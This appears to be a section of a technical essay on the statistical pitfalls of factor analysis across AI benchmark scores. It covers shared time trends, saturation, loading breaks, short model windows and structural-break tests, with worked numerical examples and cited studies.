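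Safety scores also change, but they don't always improve. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open-source chat models on trust benchmarks and found that 19 of the 40 changes between generations were declines. The average size of a change, regardless of direction, was 8.0 percentage points, while independent sampling error alone would be expected to produce 2.2 points.

A trend in the factor itself does little harm, because PCA can find a rising ability as easily as a stable one. Unrelated skills that each follow their own trend cause more serious problems.

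### How a shared trend creates correlation

Suppose release date explains half the variance in each of 20 benchmarks, and the remaining variance is uncorrelated between benchmarks. Each benchmark then has a correlation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with date, so any two have a correlation of 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5 with each other. The leading eigenvalue would be 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, or just over half the total variance of 20. An analyst could easily mistake this shared dependence on date for general ability.

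Scores on real benchmarks follow release date about this closely. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer found that a straight line in release date explained 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. Date alone would give these two benchmarks a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72) = 0.58. After adjusting for date, their scores still had a correlation of 0.47, which implies a correlation of about 0.76 before the adjustment. The shared trend therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the original correlation.

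Epoch AI mentions this problem as a limitation of its analysis of rank correlations between benchmarks. Benchmarks that cover many years with only a few models tend to show higher correlations. One example is METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. Its results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any benchmark would rank models so far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks may also share as few as five models. With five models, two unrelated rankings reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

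PCA can find false common factors in unrelated series that trend over time, even when the trends point in different directions. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2026), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated 100 unrelated series. Half were pure noise, and half were random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. With 100 observations, the first three principal components appeared to explain 38% of the variance, and a Bai–Ng criterion for the number of factors always selected at least two. Longer samples made the error worse. But when half the series followed one common random walk, the same criterion correctly selected a single factor every time.

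A benchmark-specific skill could drift like this if each new model inherits the strengths and weaknesses of its predecessor. Projection would make this drift smaller relative to a real factor, provided the characteristics explain that factor's loadings. It would not remove the drift, because an average of unrelated drifting series also drifts.

Hamilton and colleagues instead predict each series from its own past values and run PCA on the prediction errors. With one-step-ahead predictions, this correctly found no factors in any of their samples of 100 observations. An evaluator could likewise predict each model's scores from those of its predecessor in the same family. However, a family of four models provides only three comparisons. Subtracting one noisy score from another also roughly doubles the noise variance, and the difference measures how much a model improved rather than how capable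 it is.

### Saturation

On a logistic curve, the effect of a small change in ability on the score is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the score as a fraction. This product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a benchmark's loading falls to about a fifth as models improve from 50% to 95%. At the pace estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, scores on a benchmark with a slope of 2.7 would rise that much in two years. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which states that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

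The loss of information depends on the kind of noise. The variance of sampling error is also proportional to s(1 − s), so the benchmark's contribution to signal strength falls to a fifth if there is no other noise. If most of the noise comes from wording or marking and stays the same size, the contribution falls to 1/28.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models can't be reliably told apart and are close to the highest score anyone could expect. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

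saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation (at least 0.7), and 14 of these were above 0.9. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues define sample size. They use the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating. If the top model scores 95% on 400 questions and the fifth scores 92%, their formula gives 0.86, which is high. With the full 400 as the sample size, it gives 0.05, which is low. When they used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation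 band, out of five.

The index also uses only the top five models. A benchmark that no longer separates them may still separate weaker models, so its loading can be high in a table of models with a wide range of ability and close to zero in a table of only the top models.

Taking the log-odds of the scores fixes much of this, because the loading then stays the same however high the scores go. But it can't restore information missing from the scores, so the log-odds are less precise at high scores. With 200 questions, their standard error is 0.14 at a score of 50% and 0.32 at 95%. Epoch AI therefore calculates a domain version of its Capabilities Index only for models that score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain.

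Another problem is that wrong answer keys can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Suppose the highest possible score is 94%, and two models would score 95.3% and 99.3% on a clean version, a difference of 2 in log-odds. Their actual scores would be 89.5% and 93.4%, a difference of only 0.5. An analyst can include the ceiling in the fitted curve, but it is hard to estimate while scores are still rising. Krakauer fitted a ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond, but *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) lists a best score of 94.6%.

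### Why the number of factors changes

Saturation can make one ability look like two. Suppose maths and coding each have a loading of 10 on a single ability among older models. Among newer models, the maths test is nearly saturated and its loading has fallen to 2, while coding is still at 10. There are equal numbers of older and newer models, ability has a variance of one in each group, and there is no noise. After subtracting each group's means, the covariance matrix for all the models is the average of the two groups' matrices:

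| | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 52 | 60 |
| Coding | 60 | 100 |

Each group has exactly one factor, but the combined table has two, with eigenvalues of 140.6 and 11.4. The second factor explains 7.5% of the variance.

Econometricians have a general version of this result. Duan, Bai and Han (2021), in *Quasi-maximum likelihood estimation of break point in high-dimensional factor models*, explain that a model whose loadings change at some date fits the data exactly as well as one with constant loadings and possibly more factors. They call the factors in the second model pseudo-factors. In the example, one pseudo-factor equals ability for the older models and zero for the newer ones, and the other does the reverse. PCA finds combinations of the two. The effect on the number of factors depends on how the loadings change:

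- If the new loadings follow a different pattern from the old ones, the number of factors can double.
- If a factor appears or disappears, the full table has as many factors as the period with more of them.
- If the new loadings are only combinations of the old ones, the number stays the same. With one factor, this means that every loading changes by the same proportion.

The last case is easy to confuse with a change in the models. If the leading models become more similar in ability, all the covariances shrink together, as if every loading had fallen. Similarly, *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data* (2023) found that fewer US economic series appeared to have changed loadings when the analysis allowed for a change in the variance of the factors, at least with two to four factors.

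New training methods can create a real factor. When some developers began training models to reason at length before answering, models started to differ in a way that earlier ones had not. If every developer then adopts the method to the same degree, the factor disappears, even though the models keep the skill.

A factor can also reflect when people used certain tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* has an axis for older question-answering tests that may be an example. The paper leaves this axis out of its forecasts because newer models' positions on it come from an assumption rather than from scores.

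To tell these cases apart, an analyst can count factors within shorter periods. *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) uses the term "effective factors" for those needed within one stable period. If each half of a leaderboard has one factor and the whole has two, a change in loadings is a likely explanation. But each half has fewer models, so a weak second factor may be present and go undetected.

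### The rise and fall of the leading factor

Krakauer looked for such changes in the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. More than half the scores were missing, so the comparison over time uses only the models with scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Variance explained by the first component |
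|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks capabilities rose together while every developer was building larger models in the same way, then diverged as developers specialised and began to train reasoning models.

The samples are too small to establish this. With four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain about 72% of the variance on average for three models and about 60% for four, so the first and last rows are close to what noise would produce. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to test for a second factor, and parallel analysis kept only one factor wherever it could be applied.

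The fall from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data, but with seven or eight models, a drop in the mean correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 could easily be chance. The fall could also be explained by the models in the second period differing less in ability. If ability varied about 45% less and nothing else changed, the mean correlation would drop by this much. Ability probably did vary somewhat less, because the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one only six months.

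Krakauer added the models one at a time, recalculated the first component's share after each, and found a significant change in early 2024 (p = 0.004). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each calculation reuses all the earlier models, so the shares move smoothly even when nothing has changed. The significance test compares them with randomly shuffled sequences, which don't move smoothly. Krakauer warns about this overlap. The share also changed little, peaking at 95.5% and ending at 93.3%.

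After removing the first component from five benchmarks (the same four plus GPQA Diamond), the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. Krakauer interprets these as trade-offs between skills. However, removing the first component from five benchmarks with equal loadings and equal, independent noise produces an average correlation of −0.25 by arithmetic alone.

MATH and GPQA Diamond stayed positively correlated (0.59), as did GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. But the first pair is also harder, and the analysis used raw percentages, so the same pattern could appear if scores on the easy tests levelled off while scores on the hard ones kept rising. Repeating the analysis with log-odds would help separate these explanations.

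The evidence for one strong factor is better. Among the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance before date adjustment and 77% after it. Its weights were also stable. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the sample caused the largest shift, a rotation of 6.4 degrees (a cosine of 0.994 between the old and new weights).

### Short windows of models

The simplest remedy is to analyse only models released close together. Fan and colleagues designed projected PCA for short windows like this.

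Dividing models into short time windows weakens the signal. Suppose 60 models are spread evenly over four years, and an evaluator divides them into four one-year windows of 15. Within each window, the variance in ability that comes from steady progress falls by a factor of 16, while the detection threshold doubles. Differences between models of similar age would have to make up for this. A suite of 40 benchmarks may not be enough to detect the factor, so short windows are better suited to tables with thousands of test items. Even in those tables, items that every model in the window passes contribute nothing.

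Separate windows also can't measure progress. Each analysis subtracts its own row means and sets the variance of its factor to one, so a score of 1.5 in 2025 represents a different ability from a score of 1.5 in 2026. The evaluator would have to include some of the same models in both windows to connect the scales.

Rolling estimates move the window forward a few models at a time to show how the loadings change. The overlap between windows makes the curves smoother but adds no information. With 15 models in each window and a noise variance of one, the standard error of a single loading is about 1/√15 = 0.26, even if the factor is known. The standard error of the difference between two separate windows is 0.37, so a benchmark whose loading fell from 1 to 0.2 would show a significant change only about 60% of the time.

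Projection helps because it can track the average loading of a category instead of each benchmark's loading. For ten coding benchmarks with independent noise, the standard error of the change falls from 0.37 for a single benchmark to about 0.12 for the average. The evaluator would see that coding tests as a group had become less informative, but not which ones.

### Tests for breaks and time-varying loadings

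A test for breaks is used to find a date when the loadings changed. Duan and colleagues first estimate the pseudo-factors from the full table. For each possible date, they calculate the pseudo-factors' covariance matrices before and after it, and choose the date that gives the best fit across the two periods. If the break adds pseudo-factors, the probability that the estimated date is exactly right approaches one as the table grows.

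This works for one sudden change that affects many benchmarks at once, such as the arrival of reasoning models, but benchmarks saturate at different times. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey, describes the assumption of a common break date as the major restriction of most studies in this area. Methods for several breaks exist, but *Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* requires every period to contain at least a fixed share of the observations. With 60 models and four equal periods, each period again has 15 models.

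In their 2024 work on weak factors, Fan and colleagues developed a test for a change in one row's loadings. They applied it to individual S&P 500 stocks before and after three recessions, and found many breaks among financial companies in 2008 and among health care and real estate companies during the COVID-19 recession. An evaluator could use the test to check each benchmark before and after a known event. With 40 benchmarks and a 5% significance level, about two would show a break by chance.

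Other methods let the loadings change continuously. In *Estimating a Large Covariance Matrix in Time-varying Factor Models* (2019), each loading is a smooth function of time. This suits benchmarks that saturate gradually but would smooth over a sudden change in training methods. *State-Varying Factor Models of Large Dimensions* (2018) makes the loadings depend on an observed condition, which for AI models could be the amount of reasoning they do before answering. Both methods need many rows and many columns. For example, with 60 models, an estimate for one date that gives weight to only the nearest fifth uses 12 models.

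The loadings can also depend on characteristics that change over time, as Fan and colleagues describe in their 2020 review. This approach suits saturation well because the logistic curve predicts how a benchmark's loading should fall as the benchmark saturates. Each year, the characteristic could be the benchmark's average score among the previous year's models.

*Semiparametric Conditional Factor Models in Asset Pricing* offers an alternative to projected PCA, called regressed PCA, that is safer when characteristics change over time. It regresses each column's scores on the characteristics, then runs PCA on the coefficients. It doesn't need many columns, and it allows some scores to be missing. But each model needs at least as many scores as there are coefficients, and preferably several times more, or the coefficients will be mostly noise. In the data for *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities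 Index*, the average test-taker has only about six scores, barely enough for a constant and one or two characteristics.
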